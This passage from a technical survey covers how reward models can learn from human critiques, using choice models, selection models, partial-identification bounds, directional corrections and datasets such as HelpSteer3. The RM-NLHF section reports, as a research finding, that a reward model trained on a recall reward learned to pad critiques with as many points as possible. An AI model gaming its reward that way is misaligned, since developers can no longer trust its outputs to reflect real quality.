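To learn a person's reward, the system shows one trajectory and asks for a remark. Adding $\psi_l$ to the trajectory's embedding gives an imaginary improved trajectory. The explicit comparison is that the person prefers this to the original:

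$$P_{\text{explicit}} = \sigma\big(r(\phi + \psi_l) - r(\phi)\big)$$

The implicit comparison is that the person also prefers it to the result of some other remark *l′* that they could have made:

$$P_{\text{implicit}} = \sigma\big(r(\phi + \psi_l) - r(\phi + \psi_{l'})\big)$$

The total loss adds the negative logarithms of both probabilities, averaging the second over a sample of other remarks.

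Suppose acting on "move farther from the stove" adds 2 points of reward and acting on "move faster" adds 1. The explicit comparison gives the first remark a probability of 0.88, and the implicit one gives 0.73. If the two values were reversed, these probabilities would fall to 0.73 and 0.27. The implicit comparison therefore provides most of the evidence about which change matters more.

Neither comparison contains a tolerance limit. If the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, $\phi$ cancels from both formulas, so the remark has the same effect however close to the stove the robot was. Yang and colleagues used a neural network, which can represent a reward that levels off or falls, but their loss uses only the direction and relative value of a remark and doesn't include silence as an option.

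In the simulations, an artificial critic chose an attribute at random with probabilities

$$\text{softmax}\big(w \odot (\theta^* - \theta^0)\big)$$

Here $\theta^0$ lists the attributes of the trajectory shown, $\theta^*$ lists those of the best one, *w* holds the weights in the reward, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists item by item. This is a salience critic with gaps measured from the ideal instead of from a limit. If distance from the stove has a weight of 2 and falls short by 1, while speed has a weight of 1 and falls short by 3, the products are 2 and 3. The critic then comments on speed 73 per cent of the time, despite caring more about distance from the stove. Every sentence has an embedding of about the same length, so the implicit comparison could give speed a large weight because of its large shortfall, unless the critic also sees trajectories with other faults.

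The reward model learned faster from this critic than from pairwise comparisons in both environments. Training with both parts of the loss also worked better than training with either alone. The simulated critic picks remarks much as the implicit comparison assumes, so these results do not show whether people pick remarks that way.

Ten participants taught a robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 rounds of remarks and 20 rounds of comparisons, with half starting with remarks and half with comparisons. Subjective scores were 23.9 per cent higher on average for remarks. Participants took 11.3 per cent less time per query with remarks, including typing, partly because they watched one trajectory instead of two. Nine participants found remarks time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons, but eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for remarks.

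The study supports the method as a whole, but it did not test the implicit comparison separately, and 10 people is a small sample. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* that the same people had just used language to correct the robot in another experiment, which may have influenced their answers.

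Hirota and colleagues extended the method by choosing which trajectory to show next. They assign each possible remark a probability, which increases with how well the remark matches the difference between the person's best trajectory and the one shown. The system then shows the trajectory whose remark should provide the most information about the reward. In a study with 10 people, choosing trajectories this way raised subjective scores by 8.31 per cent compared with showing them at random.

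Other researchers combine verbal feedback with comparisons. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024) use a language model to estimate a distribution over possible preferences from language feedback and rankings. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds people's free-text reasons to their choices, so that the reward model relies less on features that just happen to accompany the preferred output.

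### Separate equations for mention and direction

A full choice model requires a list of all the remarks a critic might make. An analyst who cares only about harshness can use a smaller model with two equations, one for whether the critic mentions harshness and one for the direction:

$$m^* = z'\gamma + u, \qquad d^* = x'\delta + e$$

The critic mentions harshness if $m^*$ is above zero. A critic who does so writes "too harsh" if $d^*$ is above zero and "too soft" otherwise. The covariates *x* predict the direction, and *z* contains the same covariates plus anything else that affects attention. The errors *u* and *e* are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The three possible records then have probabilities

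$$P(\text{no mention}) = \Phi(-z'\gamma)$$

$$P(\text{"too harsh"}) = \Phi_2(z'\gamma,\, x'\delta;\, \rho)$$

$$P(\text{"too soft"}) = \Phi_2(z'\gamma,\, -x'\delta;\, -\rho)$$

where $\Phi_2$ is the probability that two standard normal variables with the given correlation both lie below the given values.

This is a version of the selection model that Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, applied to women's labour supply. In the original, as in Nelson's wage data, the analyst sees an exact number for some people only, and the second equation describes that number. If that number has error standard deviation $\sigma$, its average among the people observed is

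$$x'\delta + \rho\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z'\gamma)}{\Phi(z'\gamma)}$$

The fraction is the inverse Mills ratio, as for a one-sided bound. An ordinary regression omits this second term, so its estimates are biased. Heckman corrects this by fitting a probit for who is observed, computing the ratio for each person, and adding it to the regression as a covariate. Econometricians also call Heckman's model the type 2 Tobit model. Tobin's own model uses a single equation for both whether a household buys and how much it spends.

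The correlation $\rho$ is positive if critics are more likely to mention harshness when an output is harsher than its covariates predict. Suppose critics mention harshness in 30 per cent of critiques, and 80 per cent of these mentions are "too harsh". Without covariates, we have only these two shares to estimate three unknown quantities, so different values of $\rho$ fit equally well. The last column shows what would happen if a prompt about tone raised mentions to 60 per cent and changed nothing else.

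| Correlation | Share of all outputs on the harsh side | "Too harsh" among mentions, no prompt | "Too harsh" among mentions, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 91% | 80% | 86% |
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 80% | 71% |

We can tell the three rows apart by using the prompt, but not from the ordinary critiques alone. With 1,000 critics in each group, the drop from 80 to 71 per cent would be about three standard errors.

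Critics are likely to mention harshness more often when an output is far too harsh or far too soft, and the model's single correlation cannot represent this pattern. Heckman's wage data did not have this problem. The analyst could include in *z* the output's estimated distance from the ideal, or return to a choice model in which "too harsh" and "too soft" are separate options.

### What could shift attention but not judgment

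The prompt in the table satisfies an exclusion restriction: it affects whether critics mention harshness but not which direction they would give. Without such a variable, estimation depends heavily on the assumed error distribution. As $z'\gamma$ rises from −1 to 0 to 1, the inverse Mills ratio falls from 1.53 to 0.80 to 0.29, which is close to a straight line. If *x* and *z* contain the same covariates, the ratio is therefore hard to separate from the covariates in the regression.

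*Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that the standard estimators can perform poorly without an excluded variable, and derives conditions under which none is needed. A developer who is still collecting critiques can more simply randomise something that affects attention.

The developer could ask a random half of critics to comment on tone and the other half to comment on anything. Such messages can direct attention. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) told people which feature to focus on when comparing two robot trajectories. Their choice model gives each feature its own attention weight and sets that weight to zero for features the message doesn't name. Among 12 participants, the messages significantly improved the learned reward and reduced perceived workload.

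However, a prompt can suggest objections, just as a checklist can, so a neutral request to comment on tone is safer than "Was this too harsh?" Narrowing attention can also lose information. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, answers to such messages contained no information about how to balance the named feature against the others, and the learned reward was sometimes worse than without messages. One participant was not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature.

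The developer could vary the limit on the number of remarks, asking some critics for one and others for as many as they like. In the softmax example with the serious error, removing the limit would raise mentions of harshness from 11 to 73 per cent. Neither request names an attribute, so this method is less likely than a prompt to change how critics feel about tone. The open-ended request may still lead some critics to search for faults they would not otherwise have minded.

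**Position in the text.** Critics may overlook a harsh sentence near the end of a long output. Existing data would contain plenty of variation in position, but the assistant may put its harshest comments first when an essay is bad. Shuffling the comments at random solves that problem, but a harsh opening may still make everything after it seem harsher, so position is a weak candidate.

The factual error planted in the crowding-out test strongly shifts critics' attention, but it may also make them resent the assistant's harsh comments more.

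*Quality control, data cleaning, imputation* (2021) gives a medical example in which younger physicians may record data more diligently, so a physician's age could predict which values are missing. The equivalent for critiques is the number of remarks a person usually writes. This number is available for old critiques, but people who write more remarks may also be stricter.

### Remarks the critic never considered

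Choice models depend on knowing which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper pack will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in small navigation tasks. The expected loss is zero if the person would give the same feedback from either set and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. The largest losses occurred when the sets only partly overlapped and the person had not considered the best option. In extreme cases, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

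Errors in critique data are unlikely to cancel out, because an analyst's list of possible remarks will usually be longer than the critic's. Suppose only half of critics notice tone. If the output has no competing fault, the likelihood ratio for silence about harshness is then 0.85 instead of 0.54. An analyst who assumes that every critic considered saying "too harsh" and decided against it will again conclude that the output is milder than it is. The choice model therefore reduces the problem of silence only if it includes the chance that a critic never noticed the attribute.

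The predicted shares also depend on how the list of possible remarks is worded. If the analyst counts "too harsh" and "too severe" as separate options with the same gap of 1, the predicted share of complaints about tone rises from 73 to 84 per cent, although the output hasn't changed. Yang and colleagues' simulated critic avoids this by choosing an attribute first and then a sentence. An analyst can avoid it by grouping remarks by attribute.

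Critics may also fail to choose the most useful remark. In the mushroom experiment, people often preferred a true description to an exaggerated one that would have earned the tourist more. This helps an analyst, since true remarks are easier to interpret. But Chakraborty and colleagues found that restaurant reviewers do not choose which attributes to mention by importance, which is more damaging. If a critic complains about a formatting fault because it is easy to describe, the analyst will infer from the implicit comparison that fixing the format is worth more than softening the tone.

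A lower $\beta$ weakens such conclusions, but the developer cannot estimate $\beta$ from the choices alone. The formula contains only the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so a careless critic with strong preferences looks the same as a careful critic with weak ones. To tell them apart, the developer needs outputs whose reward differences are already known, or an assumption about how strongly critics feel.

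## Using bounds without a model of the critic

Choice and selection models extract a lot of information from each critique, but they depend on assumptions about what critics consider, how consistently they choose and how their errors are distributed. An analyst who trusts none of these assumptions can still take "too harsh" to mean only that the output's harshness is above some limit.

Without a model of the critic, the answer is usually only a range. This is partial identification, where even unlimited data would narrow a quantity only to a set of values. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes an approach that starts with what the data alone imply, then adds assumptions in steps to show how much each contributes.

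### What inequalities imply about an average

If each output's harshness *h* lies between known bounds *l* and *u*, the average harshness lies between the averages of the bounds:

$$E[l] \le E[h] \le E[u]$$

In the essay example, this gives 3.1 to 7.0, the same range that Turnbull's estimator allowed. That range still depends on reading silence as "within the limits". If an output that drew no critique could lie anywhere from 0 to 10, the range widens to between 1.9 and 9.5, which is of little use.

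Both ranges also depend on the scale having a minimum and a maximum. If harshness had no maximum, "too harsh" would give bounds of 6 and infinity, *E[u]* would be infinite, and the remarks would set only a lower bound on the average. For example, moving 1 per cent of the outputs from a harshness of 7 to 1,007 would raise the average by 10 points without changing any remarks. If silence means "within the limits", the median would still be between 2 and 6 however harsh the worst outputs were, because 7 per cent of outputs lie below 2 and 69 per cent lie below 6.

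Collecting more critiques does not narrow such a range. In the earlier selection example, critics mentioned harshness in 30 per cent of critiques, and 80 per cent of these mentions were "too harsh". Without a model of when critics mention harshness, the share of all outputs on the harsh side could be anything from 24 per cent, if none of the outputs without a mention are on that side, to 94 per cent, if all of them are.

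Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, show how to account for sampling error in a range like this. The true value can be close to only one end, so a 95 per cent interval needs a margin of about 1.64 standard errors at each end instead of the usual 1.96. They use a larger margin when the range is very narrow. With 1,000 critiques, the interval runs from 22 to 95 per cent. A million critiques would narrow it by only about 3 percentage points, while asking some of the silent critics a direct question could narrow it much more.

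### Manski and Tamer's bounds

Analysts often want to know how an outcome *y* changes with the hidden value, where *y* is something they observe exactly, such as whether a student ignores the assistant's comments. *Inference on Regressions with Interval Data on a Regressor or Outcome* (Manski and Tamer, 2002) derives bounds on this relationship from three assumptions.

1. Interval: the hidden value always lies between its recorded bounds, so *l ≤ h ≤ u*.
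2. Monotonicity: the average of *y* moves in only one direction as *h* rises. Here, harsher comments never make students less likely to ignore them.
3. Mean independence: if the analyst knew *h*, the bounds would not help to predict *y*, so *E[y | h, l, u] = E[y | h]*.

The assumptions place no restriction on where the values lie within their intervals, so the analyst needs no normal curve. For an increasing relationship, they imply

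$$\sup_{u' \le h} E[y \mid l', u'] \;\le\; E[y \mid h] \;\le\; \inf_{l' \ge h} E[y \mid l', u']$$

The left side is the highest average among groups whose intervals lie entirely below *h*, and the right side is the lowest average among groups whose intervals lie entirely above *h*.

Suppose students ignore 11 per cent of the comments that critics call "too soft" (harshness below 2) and 73 per cent of those they call "too harsh" (above 6). The share ignored at a harshness of 5 must then be between 11 and 73 per cent. Comments from 2 to 6, on which the critics are silent, do not affect this bound because that interval contains 5. Critics with other limits can tighten the bound. If students ignore 27 per cent of the comments that a second group of critics places below 4, the range becomes 27 to 73 per cent.

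Manski and Tamer applied their methods to wealth brackets in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, and to income brackets in the Current Population Survey. Such brackets are common because about one in three respondents who report owning an asset can't or won't estimate its value, according to *The Effect of Unfolding Brackets on the Quality of Wealth Data* (2006).

Two of the assumptions, mean independence and monotonicity, are doubtful for critiques. Molinari warns that mean independence may fail if the censoring is endogenous, a problem closely related to the failure of coarsening at random. It would fail here if students who complain about harshness are also quicker to ignore comments of any kind. Monotonicity fails for the reward because the reward rises up to the ideal point and then falls. The bounds therefore apply to reward only on one side of the ideal point,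 and the analyst does not know where that point is.

### Corrections that give only a direction

Robotics researchers have used inequalities to find the ideal itself. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020), a person watches a robot move and presses a key that means, for example, "up" or "left". The key gives the direction of the correction but not its size.

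The robot plans its motion by minimising a cost *J*, which is a weighted sum of known features plus a fixed term for missing its target. The person's true weights $\theta^*$ are unknown. Jin and colleagues assume only that a correction *a* points in a direction that lowers the true cost:

$$\langle -\nabla J(\theta^*),\, a \rangle > 0$$

Doubling the correction does not change this inequality, so its size is irrelevant. The cost is linear in the weights, and so is its gradient. The condition therefore becomes

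$$c^\top \theta^* + b < 0$$

where the robot can compute *c* and *b* from the correction and its current motion. Geometrically, the inequality is a flat cut through the space of possible weights, and the robot discards everything on the wrong side.

The cut always passes through the robot's current guess, because the current motion is already optimal for that guess. A guess near the edge of the remaining region might lose only a sliver, so the robot picks the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside. With *r* weights, each correction then removes at least a share 1/*r* of the remaining volume:

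$$\text{Vol}(\Omega_k) \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)\text{Vol}(\Omega_{k-1})$$

In a simulated pendulum task with four weights between 0 and 5, this guarantees that the region shrinks to the volume of a cube with sides of 0.2 within 55 corrections. The limit grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, so for 20 weights it is about 1,500 corrections. A region of small volume can also be long and thin, which would leave some weights uncertain. The method therefore suits a reward with a few named attributes, but not a neural reward model with millions or billions of parameters.

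Jin and colleagues tested the method on 17 volunteers, who taught a simulated robot arm and quadrotor drone to avoid obstacles the robots had no information about. Each person played five rounds of each game with this method and five with an earlier one that also used the size of each correction, measured by how long the person held a key.

| Outcome | Game | Direction only | Direction and size |
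|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds | robot arm | 98% | 80% |
| Successful rounds | quadrotor | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per successful round | robot arm | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Corrections per successful round | quadrotor | 3.3 | 12.2 |

All four differences were statistically significant. They show that the direction of feedback alone can be enough to teach a task, even with novice teachers. They do not isolate the benefit of ignoring the feedback's size, because the earlier method also updated its weights differently, by small steps instead of cuts.

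In one test, one person taught a real quadrotor to fly through a gate and land on a target. The first flight missed the gate, the second was too low, and the third triggered an emergency stop near a pillar. After one correction on each of these flights, the fourth succeeded. Three corrections cannot have determined all seven weights that the simulated quadrotor used, but the motion often becomes acceptable long before the weights are known. In the pendulum simulations, the motion settled after about 10 corrections and the weights after about 20.

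*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) extends the idea to safety constraints. In model predictive control (MPC), the robot keeps replanning a short distance ahead. Each correction makes two cuts, one from its direction, as before, and one from its timing. People usually intervene before a robot leaves the region they consider safe, so the true constraint must still permit the robot's current plan. The timing cut does not carry over to critiques, because a critic who writes "too harsh" normally does so after the output has crossed the limit.

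Xie and colleagues prove that if the initial set of candidate constraints contains the acceptable ones, the robot will find an acceptable constraint within a fixed number of corrections. If the set contains no acceptable constraint, the algorithm can report that no candidate fits. In two simulated games and a water-pouring task with a real robot arm, people needed at most tens of corrections.

### Narrowing down one critic's ideal point

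The same reasoning works for critiques on a single scale. Suppose other people have already rated the harshness of each output, but a new critic's ideal point and tolerance limits are unknown. If the critic calls an output rated 7 "too harsh", their ideal point must be below 7. If they also call an output rated 6.2 "too harsh", the upper bound drops to 6.2 and the first critique becomes redundant. If they then call an output rated 3 "too soft", their ideal point must be between 3 and 6.2.

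This argument needs fewer assumptions than the interval likelihood. The analyst does not have to know the critic's limits or interpret silence. The argument also does not require censoring to be independent, because a true inequality stays true however the developer chose the outputs and whatever prompted the critic to write. The analyst still has to assume that the remark is about harshness and that its direction is correct.

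The range can stop shrinking well before it narrows to a single value. If the critic accepts anything between 3.2 and 6, their remarks will never rule out a value in that interval. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people correct every motion that differs from the one they want. That assumption fails for critics who tolerate small deviations, however many outputs they read.

Pooling critics is also risky. If one person's ideal is 3 and another's is 7, their remarks would contradict each other without either person being wrong. Each critic, or each group of critics with similar tastes, therefore needs separate cuts. Even one person can be inconsistent. Jin and colleagues note that their method may fail if someone first steers the robot towards one good solution and later towards a different one.

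### When remarks contradict each other

Suppose the same critic says "too harsh" about an output at 2.5, perhaps because the output was vague and the critic chose the wrong word. The ideal would then have to be below 2.5 and above 3, so no value satisfies both bounds.

An empty range at least reveals a problem, although it does not show which remark is wrong. A mistaken "too harsh" at 3.3 would be worse, because it would leave a range of 3 to 3.3, which looks precise but excludes the true value if the ideal is 4. Molinari describes a similar danger in regression with interval data, where a wrong model can make the estimated set misleadingly narrow.

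Hard cuts become less reliable as remarks accumulate, because a single error permanently excludes the true ideal. If each remark has an independent 5 per cent chance of pointing the wrong way, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 remarks does so.

One remedy is to keep every value that contradicts no more than a set number of remarks. Allowing one error in the example leaves two separate ranges, 0 to 2.5 and 3 to 6.2. A further "too soft" at 2.8 would eliminate the lower range. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a related approach to comparisons between robot movements. It collects preferences in batches, decides each cut by a vote within the batch, and makes the cut conservative enough that a few false preferences have little effect. The method matched or beat existing ones when all preferences were correct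 and did significantly better when many were false. The number of errors to allow is hard to choose, because allowing too few can exclude the true value and allowing too many leaves a wide range.

Another remedy makes ideals that conflict with a remark less likely instead of ruling them out. The table compares two versions for the four contradictory remarks, with every ideal from 0 to 10 equally likely at the start. The first gives each remark a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The second uses a logistic curve with a spread of one point, which makes errors more likely near the ideal.

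| Ideal point | Remarks contradicted | Probability, constant error rate | Probability, logistic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2.5 | 1 | 43% | 45% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2 | under 1% | 14% |
| 3 to 6.2 | 1 | 55% | 40% |
| above 6.2 | 2 or 3 | 1% | 1% |

The two versions differ most on ideals between 2.5 and 3. An ideal in that range contradicts two remarks, so a constant error rate nearly rules it out. With logistic errors, the most probable ideal is about 2.7, because both mistakes would then be small. We can't tell from the remarks which version is right. Using probabilities keeps one mistaken remark from ruining the estimate, but it requires a model of the critic, which the inequalities were meant to avoid.

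### Choosing a policy from a set of rewards

A developer eventually has to choose a level of harshness to train the assistant towards. If the ideal lies between 3 and 6.2, some choices are clearly wrong. For example, raising an output's harshness from 6.2 to 7 makes it worse wherever the ideal falls in that range.

Choosing a target within the range requires another rule. A cautious developer could minimise the largest possible loss. With the usual squared penalty, this means aiming for the midpoint, 4.6, where the loss is at most 2.56. If the loss were instead proportional to the error, and excess harshness were penalised twice as heavily as excess softness, the target would be about 4.1.

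Worst-case rules can also be too cautious. Suppose comments with a harshness of 4.6 are worth 8 points minus the harshness penalty, so their reward is between 5.4 and 8, while declining to comment is worth 5.5 whatever the critic's ideal. A developer who maximises the worst outcome would make the assistant decline. A developer who minimises regret, the gap between the chosen option and the best one in hindsight, would choose the comments, because they can fall short by less than 0.1 point while declining can fall short by 2.5.

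Under either rule, the developer should also allow for sampling error in the range. Molinari cites Henry and Onatski's argument that someone who wants a robust decision may prefer a confidence region that covers the whole set of possible values. This region is wider than Imbens and Manski's interval for the true value.

A developer can check whether a range of possible ideals is narrow enough to help by counting how many pairs of outputs it ranks. The critic prefers the output closer to the ideal, so when two outputs differ only in harshness, their ranking is certain only if the midpoint between them lies outside the range. With the essay assistant's usual distribution, a range of 3 to 6.2 ranks 28 per cent of random pairs, and a range of 4 to 5 would rank 74 per cent. The developer could train an ordinary reward model on the ranked pairs and collect direct comparisons for the rest.

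These methods don't work when the set of possible ideals is too wide. If a critic only writes "too short", the ideal length has a lower bound but no upper bound, so every target has an unlimited worst-case loss. Bounds on the ideal level of each attribute also leave open how much each attribute matters, so even narrow bounds can't determine how to trade off harshness against accuracy.

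## What trained reward models have gained from critiques and other partial feedback

The methods described so far show what an analyst may conclude from a remark, but researchers have only partly tested whether these methods improve reward models. Some have trained reward models with censored likelihoods, but on simulated ratings and stop signals. Others have used thousands of human critiques without modeling the critics' limits.

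### Ratings and stop signals

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) trained a single reward model on four kinds of feedback about simulated agents: comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals. Each kind has its own likelihood, and the training objective sums the log-likelihoods, so nobody has to decide by hand how much a rating counts relative to a comparison.

Ratings enter through an interval likelihood. If the agent's behaviour $\xi$ has total reward $R(\xi)$, the probability of rating *k* is

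$$P(k \mid \xi) = F\big(\psi_k - R(\xi)\big) - F\big(\psi_{k-1} - R(\xi)\big)$$

where *F* is the logistic cumulative distribution and the $\psi$ are cut-points between neighbouring ratings. This is the ordered logit model with the reward itself as the latent value. A rating of 2 out of 5 therefore bounds the reward directly, whereas "too harsh" bounds only one attribute.

For stop signals, a supervisor watches the agent and ends the run when its performance has become too poor. Let $\Delta_t$ be the reward that the agent gave up at step *t* by not taking the best action. The probability that a supervisor who has not yet intervened does so at step $\tau$ is

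$$h(\tau) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\tau - t}\, \Delta_t\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ measures the supervisor's impatience and $\rho$ reduces the weight of older mistakes. If the run ends without a stop, the observation is right-censored, which means that the analyst has only a lower bound on the time at which the supervisor would have intervened.

If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 1, an agent that gives up 1 point at every step has a 55 per cent chance of completing three steps without a stop, while one that gives up only 0.1 points at every step has a 94 per cent chance. So the supervisor's silence is evidence of good behaviour, as the fifth premise requires. Assuming this is reasonable when the supervisor's only task is to watch for unacceptable behaviour, but less so when someone is writing a critique.

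The table shows how well agents performed after training on the learned rewards. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
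| Two-link pendulum | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| Pole balancing | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Moon landing | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

Combining all four kinds of feedback helped most on the grids. Some of that gain came from more data, because the combined model received the full supply of every kind. When Baur and colleagues held the total number of samples fixed, a single informative kind often beat a mixture on the grids. On the other tasks in the same comparison, mixtures matched or beat the best single kind.

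The shared likelihood also contributed. Training a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and averaging the rewards gave a score of only 54.9 on the cliff grid. Separately trained rewards can have different scales, so their average may mean very little.

In one test, the model assumed the wrong readiness to stop, much as an analyst might misjudge a critic's limit. The score for stop signals alone fell from 84.1 to 29.0 on the cliff grid, but the combined model still scored 100. Comparisons might similarly protect a reward model from wrong assumptions about critics. However, misjudging how reliable the demonstrations were reduced the combined score to 38.1, so the protection has limits.

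All of this feedback was simulated. The artificial supervisor stopped the agent for the reason built into the model, and the artificial rater used the same kind of cut-points as the model. Censored likelihoods can therefore train a useful reward when their assumptions hold, but these experiments did not test whether the assumptions hold for people.

### Approval without a reason

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses even simpler feedback, in which a person marks each output as good or bad. KTO trains the language model without a separate reward model. It computes an implied reward *r* from how much more likely the output has become since training began and compares it with a reference point *z*. Training increases $\sigma(\beta(r - z))$ for good outputs and $\sigma(\beta(z - r))$ for bad ones, where $\beta$ sets how sharply the value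 changes around *z*.

This resembles the logistic version of the censored loss, with *z* as the limit, but *z* measures how far the language model as a whole has moved from its starting point, not what a critic would tolerate. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) raises another problem, that a good or bad mark reflects an unknown combination of qualities. A critic who writes "too harsh" at least names the quality.

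### The HelpSteer3 critiques

Much of the recent work on human critiques uses HelpSteer3, a family of open datasets from NVIDIA. It contains two kinds of text about largely the same outputs. The first is feedback on single outputs. For each of 40,821 prompts, up to three people wrote 50 to 250 words about each of two outputs.

The second kind explains a choice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how three to five annotators compared each pair of outputs on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and the published set has 40,476 pairs. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most and discarded pairs where even those three differed widely. This filtering probably removed many of the cases in which critics had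 different limits.

Feedback on a single output suits the censoring treatment better than justifications do, because "too long" in a justification may only mean longer than the other output. That would make it a comparison rather than a bound.

RLBFF, a training method built on the single-output feedback, comes close to using only the direction of the feedback. A language model turned each piece of feedback into yes-or-no judgments on named principles, such as whether a program includes inline comments, and quoted the words supporting each judgment. "Conciseness: no" means roughly "too long", and "comprehensiveness: no" roughly "too short". The two directions stay separate here because each has its own principle, but a broad principle like "appropriate tone" would merge "too harsh" with "too soft".

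The method drops the 13.8 per cent of principles that an output fulfilled only partially. Wang and colleagues explain that "partially" could mean 10 or 90 per cent, and that annotators use "slightly" in different ways. An interval likelihood could keep these judgments as a middle category with estimated cut-points, as MAVRL does for ratings.

A stricter filter kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same output had raised a closely similar one. About 100,000 of 1.2 million principles (8 per cent) passed. The filter rejected some real matches because their wording differed too much. Even so, the low share suggests that people who read the same output often write about different things, as one would expect if they mention what stands out to them. If so, an annotator's failure to mention a fault is only weak evidence that the fault is absent.

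The conversion also introduced errors. Three volunteers checked 126 extracted principles against the original feedback, and a majority agreed with the extraction in 88.9 per cent of cases. The other 11 per cent may include wrong attributes as well as wrong directions.

Wang and colleagues report that reward models trained on these judgments can outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on matched data. The best of these models scored 81.4 per cent on JudgeBench, which mainly tests whether a judge recognises the correct answer. The best ordinary reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on plain HelpSteer3 preferences, which output only a score, reached 73.7 per cent. Generative reward models trained on the same preferences scored higher, so the yes-or-no judgments may account for only part of the gap. Also, 65 per cent of the yes-or-no judgments were "yes", so RLBFF learns a great deal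 from praise, which the censoring treatment discards.

### Rewarding agreement with a human critic

RM-NLHF, the method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trains a generative reward model to write critiques that resemble human ones. It addresses the problem that models often reach correct verdicts with flawed critiques. Critiques were flawed for 26 per cent of correct verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent from a smaller specialised model. In mathematics, by contrast, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

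"Flawed" has a specific meaning here. A language model counts the main arguments in the generated critique and in the human one, and then counts the matches. Precision *P* is the share of generated arguments that match, and recall *R* is the share of human arguments that the generated critique covers. Their combination is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A critique counts as flawed if its $F_1$ is 0.5 or less. A generated critique could therefore count as flawed because it names a real fault that the human did not mention.

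Wang and colleagues chose this measure by labelling 49 generated critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and checking how often different automatic methods agreed with the labels. A "core" argument is one that can justify the verdict by itself.

| Scoring model | No human critique | All arguments, precision | All arguments, recall | All arguments, F1 | Core arguments, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
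| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 | 39 | 46 | 42 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 | 36 | 40 | 38 | 42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 | 38 | 37 | 37 | 36 |

Human critiques clearly helped the scoring models. The advantage of core arguments over all arguments is much less certain, because it was three or four items for the two stronger models, and the weakest model did better with all arguments.

For the two stronger models, recall with all arguments agreed with the hand labels more often than precision did. Recall ignores points that the human left out, while precision counts them as errors. The result therefore suggests that many of those points were valid, although 49 items are too few to be sure.

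However, recall worked badly as a training reward. The reward model learned to write as many points as possible, and its benchmark accuracy fell. Wang and colleagues therefore used F1 on core arguments, scored by GPT-5 mini, which had agreed with 42 of the 49 labels. A wrong verdict gets 0, a correct verdict gets 1, and a correct verdict with an F1 above 0.5 also gets a bonus.

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, a second model learned to predict the bonus, and the researchers kept updating that model as the reward model changed. Omitting the bonus where there was no human critique produced worse results than using no critiques at all. Wang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting reward signals. A likelihood like MAVRL's avoids this conflict because a missing critique contributes nothing to the likelihood.

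In the main test of the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy averaged 63.4 per cent over seven benchmarks with the bonus and 61.6 per cent without it. (The paper gives the first figure as 64.8 per cent, but that is not the average of its seven scores.) The difference was larger when the reward models were used to train another language model. Four AI judges preferred outputs from the model trained with RM-NLHF in 52 per cent of cases, and those from the model trained with a verdict-only reward model in 39 per cent.

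### Turning critiques into rubrics

EnGRICH, by Li and colleagues, uses human critiques to learn what a good critique should cover. One helper model, the rubric generator, reads a prompt and two outputs and writes one to five key points, such as a specific calculation error in one output. Another, the verifier, checks whether the reward model's critique matches, misses or misstates each point. With *m* matched, *u* missing and *e* misstated points, the score is

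$$\text{Keypoint-F1} = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that matches two points, misses one and misstates one scores 0.57. Leaving out the misstated point would have raised the score to 0.67, so misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. As in RM-NLHF, only critiques with correct verdicts receive this bonus. If all eight attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict, the reward model receives feedback on which points one of them missed or misstated, then tries again.

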